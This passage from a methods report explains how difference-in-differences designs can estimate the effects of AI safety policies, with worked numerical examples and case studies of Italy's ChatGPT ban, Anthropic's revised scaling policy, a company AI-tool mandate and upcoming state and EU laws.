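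The two readings use the same arithmetic but differ in how much evidence we can have for their assumptions. On the pandemic reading, parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened without COVID-19, and we can observe both groups without COVID-19 in the years before the pandemic. On the health coverage reading, it is an assumption about how the high-scoring countries would have fared without their coverage, which we never observe. Kim and colleagues tested for parallel trends before the pandemic, so Shahn and Hatfield infer that they meant the pandemic reading. Even on that reading, the result doesn't establish that health coverage protected anyone, because countries with high coverage could have coped better for other reasons, such as wealth.

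The pandemic reading belongs to a wider class of problems in which everyone comes under a policy at once. Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage. If men's and women's quality of life would otherwise have changed by the same amount, comparing their changes gives the difference between the policy's effects on men and on women, but it doesn't give either effect on its own. California's SB 53 also took effect for every covered developer on the same day. An evaluator could ask whether it affected developers above the $500 million revenue line more than those below it, but would need baseline scores from before 2026 for both groups and still wouldn't know the size of the law's effect.

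### Three versions of parallel trends

The derivation above assumed that the groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Shahn and Hatfield call this the "untreated" version of parallel trends and define several others, two of which matter most for policies already in force.

| Version | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Untreated | E[Y₂(0,0) − Y₁(0) \| D = 1] = E[Y₂(0,0) − Y₁(0) \| D = 0] |
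| Treated | E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₁(1) \| D = 1] = E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₁(1) \| D = 0] |
| Never switch | The groups would change by the same amount if each kept its period 1 status |

The "treated" version assumes that the groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount if both had been under the policy throughout. With Early and Never firms, the formula then estimates how much the policy's effect on Never firms would have changed if they had been under the policy.

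The "never switch" version compares firms as they are. For Early and Never firms it requires

E[Y₂(1,1) − Y₁(1) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0,0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

An evaluator can check this version of the assumption while no firm changes status, because both sides are observable. It is false in the example, since Early firms gain 10 points and Never firms gain 6. It would hold if the untreated version held and the policy's effect were constant. While both groups keep their status, this version can't help estimate anything from them, because it implies that their gains differ by zero. It becomes useful once one of the groups leaves the policy.

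### Using the period after withdrawal as the reference

When a policy ends, the period after it can stand in for the missing baseline. Suppose Early firms leave the policy just before wave 3 and immediately lose all its benefits. They score 72 in that wave instead of 90. An evaluator who calls wave 2 period 1 and wave 3 period 2 can compare them with Never firms:

(72 − 80) − (62 − 56) = −14

Under the untreated version of parallel trends, the same steps as before give

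DiD = E[Y₂(1,0) − Y₂(0,0) | D = 1] − E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | D = 1]

The first term is the effect that remains after withdrawal, and the second is the effect while the policy applied. No effect remains here, so the result is 0 − 14. Reversing the sign gives 14, the effect on Early firms in wave 2, which no comparison limited to waves 1 and 2 could recover.

Under the never switch version, the formula estimates a different quantity:

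DiD = E[Y₂(1,0) − Y₂(1,1) | D = 1]

This is the effect of stopping the policy compared with continuing it. For Early firms in wave 3 it is 72 − 90 = −18, because the policy would have been adding 18 points. The formula still gives −14. It is off by 4 points because the policy's effect was growing, so Early firms would have gained more than Never firms if they had stayed under the policy. An evaluator could have caught this by comparing the two groups' gains from wave 1 to wave 2, which also differed by 4 points.

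Shahn and Hatfield think it takes some faith to fall back on the untreated version after such a check fails, because nobody can test that version on firms that were under the policy from the start. In the invented example, the fallback would be correct. In real data, a difference of 4 points before withdrawal could come from a growing effect or unequal trends.

Firms that remain under the policy can also serve as a comparison group. Middle firms are under it in both wave 2 and wave 3, and their score rises from 66 to 76. Comparing Early firms with them gives (72 − 80) − (76 − 66) = −18, the true effect of stopping. This relies on the treated version of parallel trends, which holds here because each group would have gained 10 points by staying under the policy. If both groups had spent several earlier waves under the policy, an evaluator could check whether their scores had moved together.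 An evaluator can learn little from this estimate about the effect of never having had the policy, but a company deciding whether to drop a safety rule may care more about the effect of stopping.

### Carryover

Withdrawal studies are vulnerable to carryover, an effect of past exposure that persists into later periods. A company that hires safety staff and builds testing tools to comply with a rule won't necessarily dismiss the staff or delete the tools when the rule ends, and engineers may keep running tests out of habit. The assumption of no carryover rules this out:

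Y₂(1, a₂) = Y₂(0, a₂)

Here a₂ is the firm's status in period 2, and the assumption is that only this current status matters. If Early firms keep 5 of their 14 points after leaving the policy, they score 77 in wave 3, and every estimate moves toward zero.

| Comparison firms | Version of parallel trends | No carryover | 5 points of carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Untreated | −14 | −9 |
| Never | Never switch | −14 (true effect of stopping: −18) | −9 (true effect of stopping: −13) |
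| Middle | Treated | −18 | −13 |

An evaluator who reversed the sign in the first row would conclude that the policy had added 9 points, when it had added 14. With complete carryover, the estimate in that row would be zero, and a policy that had permanently improved safety would look as if it had never worked. Carryover causes no error in the other two rows because it is part of the effect of stopping, which is small when firms keep most of the policy's benefits.

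Waiting longer can help. If the leftover benefit fell from 5 points to 2 and then to zero over successive waves, and the underlying trends continued, comparing each wave with wave 2 would give −9, −12 and −14. Estimates that level off suggest that carryover has ended. But parallel trends must then hold for longer, while firms' safety may change for unrelated reasons. Carryover also complicates other designs. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024), which concerns comparisons on either side of a cutoff, defines outcomes by a unit's whole history of exposure and needs additional assumptions when that history matters.

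### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT gave researchers a rare chance to compare the effects of imposing a restriction with the effects of lifting it. The government imposed the ban on March 31 over data privacy concerns, OpenAI cut off users in the country, and the government lifted the ban on April 28. Researchers have data from before, during and after the ban, so they can check what they would have concluded without the pre-ban data. The ban restricted access and placed no safety rule on AI developers, so its effects are not evidence of whether safety rules work. No published study appears to have used the withdrawal of an AI safety rule to estimate the rule's effects.

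Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 16 weeks of public GitHub activity by 88,022 open-source software developers in Italy, France and Portugal. Eight of the weeks preceded the ban, four fell during it and four followed it. The researchers counted new projects and code contributions as productivity, and code reviews, problem reports and discussions as knowledge sharing. They measured skill acquisition by developers' first use of new programming languages. They matched Italian developers with French and Portuguese developers who had similar profiles, earlier activity and programming languages.

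Their model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. Leaving out some control variables, it amounts to

log E[yᵢₜ] = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁(Italy × ban) + β₂(Italy × after lifting)

where yᵢₜ is user i's activity in week t, αᵢ captures stable differences between users, and γₜ captures whatever affected all three countries that week. Because the model uses logarithms, it assumes parallel trends in percentages, and each effect is a ratio. If Italian activity fell by 10% while French and Portuguese activity fell by 4%, for instance, the ratio would be 0.90 / 0.96, or about 0.94.

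Both β₁ and β₂ compare Italy with its own level before the ban, so β₂ shows how close Italian users came to their old level. It isn't a separate estimate of the effect of lifting the ban. Dividing the ratio after the ban was lifted by the ratio during the ban gives the change that a researcher without data from the first eight weeks would have seen.

| Outcome | During the ban | After lifting | Change at lifting | Change that would exactly undo the ban |
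|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.936 | 0.993 | 1.061 | 1.068 |
| Knowledge sharing | 0.972 | 1.096 | 1.128 | 1.029 |
| Skill acquisition | 0.916 | 1.013 | 1.106 | 1.092 |

Productivity fell by 6.4% when the ban began and rose by 6.1% when it ended, so the two estimates agree well. Skill acquisition also returned to about its old level, although the initial fall was significant only at the 10% level. Such agreement supports a withdrawal design, because carryover or a change in Italy's underlying trend would usually make the two estimates differ. They could still agree if the two problems happened to cancel out.

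Knowledge sharing, by contrast, barely changed during the ban and then rose to 9.6% above its earlier level after access returned. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that developers used time freed by ChatGPT to collaborate more. By that reasoning, knowledge sharing should have fallen during the ban, but the estimated fall of 2.8% is not statistically significant. Something else may have increased activity in Italy in May. A researcher with data only from April onward would have estimated the benefit of access at 12.8%, more than four times the benefit implied by the start of the ban. The study's headline figures for productivity and skill acquisition come from the ban, but its figure for knowledge sharing comes from the weeks after it.

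Even for productivity, the agreement is imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio after the ban was lifted runs from 0.94 to 1.04, so nearly all of the loss could have persisted. Bonabi and colleagues also report a fall of 15.2% among the least experienced quarter of users. This group had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, although the remaining shortfall was not statistically significant. If that shortfall was real, a withdrawal study would understate how much the ban had hurt them.

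Another study of the ban reached different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. According to Bonabi and colleagues, the study found that overall output did not change significantly and that less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They attribute the disagreement to the short window, since software projects develop over weeks. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week alone. The studies also measured output differently.

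Some Italians kept using AI tools throughout the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers could get around the ban immediately. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in productivity whether or not Copilot supported the programming languages in a project (5.2% and 8.5%), which suggests that few people switched to it. Users who evaded the ban would make its estimated effect too small both when it began and when it ended, so the two estimates could agree and still be wrong.

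### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. In principle, an evaluator could compare how Anthropic's conduct changed after this date with how conduct changed at companies that kept similar commitments. If the treated version of parallel trends holds, the difference would be the effect of dropping the pledge.

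The number of pauses is not a very informative outcome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a scenario in which one developer pauses while less careful competitors press ahead, and notes that it "has not yet arisen." The pledge had apparently not caused any such pause by February 2026. Nine months after dropping it, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. More capable models and outside pressure are likelier explanations for this pause than the loss of the pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community. A simple count would nonetheless make it look as if removing a promise to pause makes a company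 more likely to pause.

Safeguards would be a better outcome to measure if it weren't for carryover, the persistence of a policy's effects after it is withdrawn. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, including filters on model outputs and controls on who can bypass them. If the old pledge was one reason Anthropic built these protections, a withdrawal study would miss that part of the pledge's effect because the protections will remain.

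Anthropic also chose when to withdraw the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." If competition was already changing how Anthropic tested and released models, its conduct might have diverged from other companies' even if it had kept the pledge.

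Several other things changed at almost the same time. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, so comparing Anthropic with other AI companies would estimate the effect of the whole package. On the day it took effect, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its restrictions on military use. The other companies did not face that ultimatum, so the comparison wouldn't remove the ultimatum's effect. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

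Interference would further complicate the comparison, because Anthropic meant its policy to change what its rivals did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls this a "Race to the Top," in which other companies match responsible practices because they compete for the same employees and customers. If dropping the pledge lowered Anthropic's safety score by 10 points and its competitors' scores by 4, difference-in-differences would estimate an effect of −6, which understates the fall in Anthropic's score and omits the fall in its competitors' scores.

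There is also only one company to study. If an evaluator compared Anthropic with the other eleven companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, a permutation test could not produce a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Anthropic did not leave a long record of graded outcomes either. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that Anthropic set goals on February 19, 2026, five days before the new policy took effect, and later reported meeting one of them, on internal testing of its safeguards, ahead of schedule. Nobody graded its progress toward the same goals while the pledge was in force.

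A modest study might still be possible for an outcome with dated public records, such as the number of days between the end of a model's safety testing and its release. The evaluator could check whether this outcome followed similar trends at Anthropic and at companies that kept their pledges before February 2026, and whether the trends diverged afterward. Even a clear divergence would reflect the whole February revision, and possibly the dispute with the Defense Department, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of the pledge itself.

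## Staggered adoption when measurement starts after the first adopters

When firms adopt a policy at different times and measurement starts late, only the earliest adopters lack a baseline. In the invented example, scoring begins in wave 1, when Early firms are already under the policy. Middle firms adopt in wave 2 and Late firms in wave 3, so both groups have at least one score from before they adopted. An evaluator can run a separate difference-in-differences for each of these two groups around its adoption date and combine the results.

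### Effects by cohort and period

Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, sets out a method that he and Pedro Sant'Anna developed for this situation. It starts from the average effect on one cohort (the firms that adopt in the same period) at one date:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g]

G is the wave in which a firm adopts, Yₜ(g) is its outcome in wave t if it adopts in wave g, and Yₜ(0) is its outcome if it never adopts. In the example, ATT(2, 3) is the 14-point effect on Middle firms in wave 3.

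Let s be the last wave before the cohort adopts. If there is no anticipation and parallel trends holds, the two-period derivation carries over with wave s as the baseline:

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Yₛ | G = g] − E[Yₜ − Yₛ | comparison firms]

The comparison firms can be those that never adopt, or all firms that have not adopted by wave t, including not-yet-treated firms, which will adopt later. In wave 2, Late firms are not yet treated, so they can serve as a comparison for Middle firms. The formula then gives (66 − 50) − (46 − 40) = 10, the same result as using Never firms.

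By wave 3, Late firms have adopted too, so only Never firms remain as a comparison group. The effect on Middle firms is then (76 − 50) − (62 − 50) = 14, and the effect on Late firms is (62 − 46) − (62 − 56) = 10.

| Cohort | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated | Cannot be estimated |
| Middle | Not yet adopted | 10 | 14, if Never firms exist |
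| Late | Not yet adopted | Not yet adopted | 10, if Never firms exist |

If every firm had adopted by wave 3, the evaluator could not make either estimate in the last column. Comparing Middle firms with Late firms in that wave would give (76 − 50) − (62 − 40) = 4, because the policy would have raised Late firms' scores too. Callaway and Tsyawo (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends*, note that analysts usually discard all periods after the last firm adopts. The evaluator would be left with one estimate, the effect on Middle firms in their first wave under the policy.

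One way to combine the separate effects is to average each firm's effect over its time under the policy, then across firms. This gives 12 for Middle firms and 10 for Late firms, or 11 overall if the groups are equally large. Another is to average by time since adoption, which gives 10 in the first wave and 14 in the second. Only Middle firms contribute to the second figure, and Callaway warns that such averages can rise or fall just because different cohorts contribute to them.

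### Choosing the comparison firms

The choice between never-treated and not-yet-treated firms as the comparison group matters when their trends differ. Suppose Late firms had been catching up with the rest of the industry and gained 9 points between waves 1 and 2 instead of 6. Comparing Middle firms with them would give an estimated effect of 7 points instead of 10. The right comparison group is the one whose trend Middle firms would have followed without the policy.

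*Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) distinguishes two assumptions. The weaker one requires parallel trends only with never-treated firms, and only after adoption. The stronger one requires parallel trends among all cohorts in every period, which lets the analyst use any untreated group as a comparison and several earlier waves as baselines. The additional data are valuable in an industry with few firms, but the stronger assumption can fail in more ways. Callaway also mentions assuming parallel trends only among firms that eventually adopt, which could suit AI safety policies if the companies that never adopt one are very different from the rest.

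Firms that adopt after measurement begins also have pre-policy records of their other characteristics, such as the size of their safety teams. When a comparison uses only data from after a policy starts, adjusting for safety team size can remove part of the policy's effect. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, show that adjusting for a characteristic's value before adoption can be enough, given assumptions about how it would have evolved without the policy. An evaluator could then compare Middle firms with other firms whose safety teams were the same size in wave 1. Analysts commonly leave such characteristics out altogether, but this can also bias the estimate. In a study of job loss and earnings, Caetano and colleagues got estimates roughly 30% smaller when they accounted for workers' occupations with their own methods than when they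 used either of the usual approaches.

Relaxing parallel trends requires more waves of data. Callaway and Tsyawo allow an unrecorded trait of each firm, such as technical ability, to affect its trend by an amount that varies over time. With one such trait, their method needs at least two waves before adoption. Middle firms have only one, so the evaluator would have to drop them along with Early firms.

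### Losing the early adopters

For Early firms, s would be wave 0, when nobody measured anything. Early firms can't serve as a comparison group either, because the evaluator never sees their scores without the policy. Callaway gives these two reasons for leaving such firms out, and Callaway and Tsyawo call this standard practice.

Imputation, a related method, fails for early firms for the same reason. The analyst uses only observations without the policy to estimate each firm's fixed level and the shift common to all firms at each date, then adds the two to predict what adopters would have scored without the policy. For middle firms, the level is 50 and the common shift by wave 3 is 12, so the predicted score is 62. Their observed score is 76, so the estimated effect is 76 − 62 = 14. Early firms have no observations without the policy, so the analyst cannot estimate their level.

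How much it matters to miss the first adopters' baseline depends on who they were. Most states that expanded Medicaid did so in 2014 or later. Baker and colleagues list only four that expanded earlier, with 9% of the adults in their data, so a national study starting in 2013 would lose little by leaving them out. In AI, the first company to publish a safety policy was Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models in the world. A scorecard that began in 2024 would have no baseline for Anthropic, and the estimates would come from companies that adopted policies later.

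Suppose Early firms had 80% of all users, and Middle and Late firms had 10% each. Weighted by users, the policy's average effect on adopters in wave 3 would be 0.8 × 18 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 16.8 points. For only the cohorts with baselines, the average would be 12. Both numbers are correct, but a legislator who wanted to know how the policy affected most users would learn little from the second. The evaluator also loses evidence on the longest exposure to the policy, since only Early firms have spent three waves under it.

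An evaluator could assume that the policy affected Early firms as it later affected Middle firms, by 10 points in their first wave and 14 in their second. The assumed growth can be checked by comparing Early with Never firms between waves 1 and 2. Because neither group changes status, this comparison gives the growth in Early's effect, which is 4 points, the same as Middle's. But it does not determine the size of Early's effect. Early firms' observed scores would be the same if the policy had added 20, 24 and 28 points to scores that would otherwise have been 50, 56 and 62.

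Another response is to estimate a different effect. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) calls lingering effects from before the first period the "initial-conditions problem." It compares actual outcomes with those that would have occurred if every group had kept its period 1 status. The first adopters did keep their status, so their effect is zero by definition. This is a coherent way to evaluate later policy changes, but the zero doesn't mean that the policy had no effect on the firms that adopted it first.

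### Comparing new adopters with firms already under the policy

Early firms may look like a convenient comparison group, since their status doesn't change during the study. Comparing Middle firms with them between waves 1 and 2 gives

(66 − 50) − (80 − 70) = 6

The true effect on Middle firms is 10. Early firms gained 10 points between the waves, but would have gained only 6 without the policy. The other 4 came from the policy's growing effect, and the calculation subtracts them from Middle's gain.

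Tazhitdinova and Vazquez-Bare (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences with Unequal Baseline Treatment Status*, derive the general result. When the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy,

DiD = effect on new adopters − change in the effect on already-treated firms

Here that is 10 − 4, or 6 points. If Early's effect had grown from 10 to 28 points, the calculation would give −8, and the policy would appear harmful even though it helped every firm.

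### Two-way fixed-effects regression

An analyst can make this mistake without ever choosing Early firms as a comparison. For decades, economists usually estimated difference-in-differences with a single regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 when firm i is under the policy, and β is its coefficient. The method is called two-way fixed effects because it includes a level αᵢ for each firm and a shift φₜ common to all firms in each period. With two groups and two periods, β is the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. When firms adopt the policy at different times, β is a weighted average of many such comparisons, and Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed how to separate them.

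In the example, with four groups of equal size, the regression gives β = 8. The policy always adds at least 10 points to a firm under it, so no average of its effects can be as low as 8. The decomposition shows how the regression arrives at this number. For each comparison in the table, a change is a group's average score after the adopting group comes under the policy minus its average score before.

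| Adopting group and its comparison | Change for adopters | Change for comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle with Never | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Late with Never | 19 | 9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Middle with Late, waves 1 and 2 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Middle with Early | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Late with Early | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Late with Middle, waves 2 and 3 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0.1 |

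The last three rows, which carry half the weight, use already-treated firms as the comparison. As a result, a larger policy effect can lower the estimate. If the policy had added 28 points to Early firms in wave 3 instead of 18, β would have fallen from 8 to 5.

Dropping Early firms raises β to 10, but the regression still compares Late firms with Middle firms that have already adopted. It gives equal weight to the first-wave effects on Middle and Late firms and no weight to the second-wave effect on Middle firms, which is 14. Averaging the separate cohort effects avoids this weighting because the evaluator chooses the weights.

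The error is not always large in practice. Callaway reanalyzed data on state minimum wages and teenage employment from 2001 to 2007 and found that the regression's results were not radically different from those of the newer methods. Leaving out units already treated at the start made the regression noticeably more reliable. The error could be larger with AI safety data, since there are few firms and many adopted policies early.

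### When already-treated firms are a valid comparison

Already-treated firms are a valid comparison for later adopters if the policy's effect on them has stopped changing and the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. These conditions imply the "never switch" assumption that Shahn and Hatfield describe. The effect can be constant from the start, or it can have built up and leveled off before the study began. Tazhitdinova and Vazquez-Bare suggest that people's working hours may settle soon after an income tax changes, whereas a wealth tax keeps reducing a person's wealth for as long as it applies. Similarly, a duty to publish a safety policy could have its full effect on disclosure within months, while a duty to test models might keep improving safety for years as the testers gained experience.

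The usual check for parallel trends before the policy change is less informative when the comparison group is already treated. Between waves 1 and 2, Late firms gain 6 points and Early firms gain 10, which looks like a failure of parallel trends even though both groups would have gained 6 without the policy. The comparison can also pass the check when its estimate is wrong. If the policy had added 10, 10 and 16 points to Early firms in waves 1, 2 and 3, both groups would have gained 6 points between waves 1 and 2. The estimated effect for Late firms in wave 3 would then be (62 − 46) − (88 − 76) = 4, when the true effect is 10.

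If a gap in trends appears, researchers often assume that it would have continued and subtract it. In the example, this works for Late firms in wave 3 because the policy's effect on Early firms grows by the same 4 points each wave. The unadjusted estimate is (62 − 46) − (90 − 80) = 6, and subtracting the earlier gap of −4 gives the correct 10. If the growth had slowed, so that the policy added 10, 14 and 15 points, the unadjusted estimate would be 9 and the adjusted one 13, so the correction would increase the size of the error from 1 point to 3.

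Tazhitdinova and Vazquez-Bare describe a case from Denmark, where a 1989 reform exempted some couples from the country's wealth tax. Jakobsen and colleagues compared those couples with two groups. The first was single people in the same range of wealth, who paid the tax both before and after the reform. Before the reform, their wealth followed a similar trend to the couples'. The second was less wealthy couples, who had never paid the tax and whose wealth was on a different trend. The tax could have caused that difference by slowly reducing the wealth of the couples who were later exempted, or the groups could simply have been different. The data can't distinguish these explanations, so a linear adjustment for the difference in trends relies on an assumption about its cause. The comparison with single people avoids this problem because both groups were paying the tax before the reform.

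### Difference-in-differences in reverse

Comparing new adopters with an already-treated group can also correctly estimate a different effect. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Difference in differences in reverse*, studied a South Korean law limiting working hours, which applied to large firms first and to small firms a year later. In the second year, large firms were the already-treated comparison and small firms were the new adopters. Kim and Lee showed that the usual formula then estimates the effect the law would have had on small firms in the period before it applied to them. They found that the law reduced working hours and raised real weekly wages.

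The derivation requires each outcome to depend only on the firm's current status. With N for the new adopters and A for the already-treated firms, the formula is

DiD = E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) | N] − E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(1) | A]

Under the "treated" version of parallel trends, the last term equals E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(1) | N], and subtracting it leaves

DiD = E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | N]

The policy's effect could grow between waves if more capable models gave safety measures more to prevent. If it added 10 points to every covered firm's score in wave 1 and 14 in wave 2, however long each firm had been covered, Middle firms would score 50 and then 70. Comparing them with Early firms would give (70 − 50) − (80 − 70) = 10. This is the effect the policy would have had on Middle firms in wave 1, but its actual effect on them in wave 2 would be 14.

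The method fails in the report's main example, where the effect grows with a firm's own experience of the policy. Middle firms would have gained 10 points from adopting in wave 1, but the formula gives 6. Tazhitdinova and Vazquez-Bare make the same criticism more generally, noting that the reverse design assumes that past exposure has no effect on current outcomes. This assumption is demanding for safety policies that require companies to build teams and tools. It is more plausible for a simple restriction that a company can follow fully on the first day.

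### A company mandate to use AI tools

No published study appears to have applied the cohort-and-period estimator to an AI safety policy. A study of one company's rule for its own staff is a close example of the design, though it had a baseline. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are sets of code changes that engineers submit for review.

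The data cover 802 software developers from January 2024 to April 2026. For the main estimates, He and colleagues used the 564 who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using the AI coding tools Cursor or Claude Code, and 113 never did.

The study compared each developer's output with that developer's own earlier output because early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they adopted. Comparing adopters with non-adopters after the mandate would have attributed this existing lead to AI. The study used the 113 non-adopters to show how output was changing across the company for other reasons.

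The date of the mandate was a poor starting point for measuring the effect of AI use, because some developers had already been using Cursor for months and others started using Claude Code at various times afterward. The mandate also applied to everyone from the same day, so there was no comparison group to separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes in June 2025. The study therefore dated exposure from each developer's first recorded use of a tool. This estimates the effect of using AI, but not how much of that use the mandate caused.

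The size of the effect depends on the method. The percentages below convert the study's results from logarithms.

| Method | Estimated increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Own past, with one company-wide shift after the mandate | 42% |
| Own past, with a separate company-wide shift each month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 18%, not statistically significant |
| Imputation | 14%, significant only at the 10% level |

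In the invented example, two-way fixed effects underestimated the policy's effect because the effect was growing. A similar bias should appear in this study, since the estimated effect was larger for developers who had used AI for more months. Yet the methods that avoid already-treated comparisons gave smaller estimates than two-way fixed effects. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect because they attribute a steep company-wide rise in pull requests in early 2026 to the calendar rather than to AI. That is possible, but if developers who had not adopted AI were also submitting more pull requests, the comparison is supposed to subtract their increase. The larger estimates are hard to rely on when the methods designed for staggered adoption don't confirm them.

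The company's records of AI use also started late, with Cursor logs beginning in February 2025. A developer who had used Cursor in 2024 would appear to have started in February 2025 at the earliest, so part of their supposed baseline would already include AI use. In the invented example, if an evaluator mistakenly recorded Early firms as adopting in wave 2, the formula would give (80 − 70) − (56 − 50) = 4 points, although the policy was adding 14 points by then.

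Studies of AI safety laws will face a similar choice of dates. A company may start testing models months before a law requires it, or publish a policy long before its staff follow it. The date of the first test under the policy would be more useful than the date on the document, if companies disclosed it.

### Which AI policy cohorts could be estimated

As of December 2026, companies' own safety policies offer the only cohorts for which an evaluator could try to estimate effects with existing scores. The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used identical indicators. Any company in both editions that published its first safety policy between the two has a baseline for disclosure, and companies without a policy by May 2024 could serve as the comparison group. Anthropic might also qualify, if the index's researchers collected their 2023 information before Anthropic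 published its policy that September. But companies supplied much of the information themselves in 2024 and none in 2023, which could have raised some scores more than others.

The last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index could provide a baseline for a company that adopted its first policy between them. The editions share 35 indicators, though the evaluator would have to exclude grades for the safety policy itself. Companies that already had policies could not be included as adopters, and they would be a doubtful comparison group. With only one or two companies in a cohort, a permutation test would have little chance of detecting an effect.

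The laws offer better prospects for future studies, provided that someone collects scores in time.

| Policy | New cohort | Possible comparison | When an estimate could be made |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that cross the computing threshold after January 2026 | Developers still below it | After each new group crosses |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly all large developers, in January 2027 | Almost none among frontier developers | Probably never as a separate effect |
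| Illinois, annual audits | Large developers, in January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million | After the first audits |
| EU, high-risk duties | Providers of stand-alone systems, in December 2027 | Makers of products containing high-risk AI | Between December 2027 and August 2028 |

The first companies covered by California's law have no similar firms outside it, but more companies will come under the law as they train larger models. A company that crosses the threshold in 2028 could have a baseline from 2027 and be compared with developers still below the threshold. Companies choose when to train such models, so the timing would not be random.

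Frontier developers below the revenue threshold could be a comparison group for the Illinois audits. An evaluator who scored both these developers and the larger companies in 2027 could estimate what the audits add for the larger companies, if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

Europe's duties for high-risk systems come closest to the staggered design. They apply to providers of stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to makers of regulated products from August 2028, so the makers could serve as a not-yet-treated comparison group for those eight months. The evaluator would need scores for both groups from before December 2027 and would have to exclude companies in both groups. After August 2028, the comparison group would have to be companies the duties never cover.

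Product makers will probably start preparing before their own deadline, and when comparison firms prepare early, the effect looks smaller. If preparing for wave 3 raised Late firms' wave 2 score by 4 points, from 46 to 50, the estimate for Middle firms would fall from 10 to (66 − 50) − (50 − 40) = 6. Firms may also have prepared for the original deadlines (August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for systems in regulated products), so even a 2027 baseline might not show how they behaved before they expected the law.

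## Which assumptions fail when firm characteristics decide the timing

Companies choose when to adopt voluntary safety policies. They also partly control when a law covers them, because a developer comes under California's SB 53 only once it trains a large enough model. Difference-in-differences removes a gap between companies with and without the policy if that gap would have stayed constant without the policy, but not if it would have grown or shrunk.

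Subtracting the true effect on adopters from the difference-in-differences leaves

DiD − ATT = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The bias is how much more adopters' scores would have risen than other firms' scores if nobody had adopted. An evaluator never observes how adopters' scores would have changed without adoption, but can often find out why firms adopted when they did, and the reason gives some idea of that change.

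### What parallel trends requires of the adoption decision

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, which they last revised in July 2026, work out which reasons for adopting are compatible with parallel trends. They write ω for whatever firms systematically act on, such as their size, last year's test results or a forecast of how risky their next model will be. Chance can also influence adoption if it has nothing to do with outcomes. Their main theorem is that parallel trends holds for every adoption rule based on ω if and only if

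E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | ω] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

In words, knowing what firms acted on must not help anyone predict how their scores would have changed without the policy.

If the condition holds, any groups formed by sorting firms on ω have the same expected change, so parallel trends holds. Suppose it fails because firms with large safety teams would have gained 8 points on average and firms with small teams would have gained 4. Parallel trends then fails under at least one adoption rule based on team size, such as a rule under which only firms with large teams adopt.

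The rule firms actually followed might still be harmless. If large-team and small-team firms adopted at the same rate, adopters and non-adopters would still have had the same average trend. Ghanem and colleagues also simulate a model in which parallel trends holds by coincidence, for particular combinations of how much decision-makers discount the future and how long shocks last. They advise against relying on such cases because evaluators rarely know the exact rule. This seems right for AI companies, because evaluators may learn from an announcement what a company's leaders were worried about, but hardly ever how the leaders weighed those worries.

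The more firms know and act on, the more parallel trends demands of their scores:

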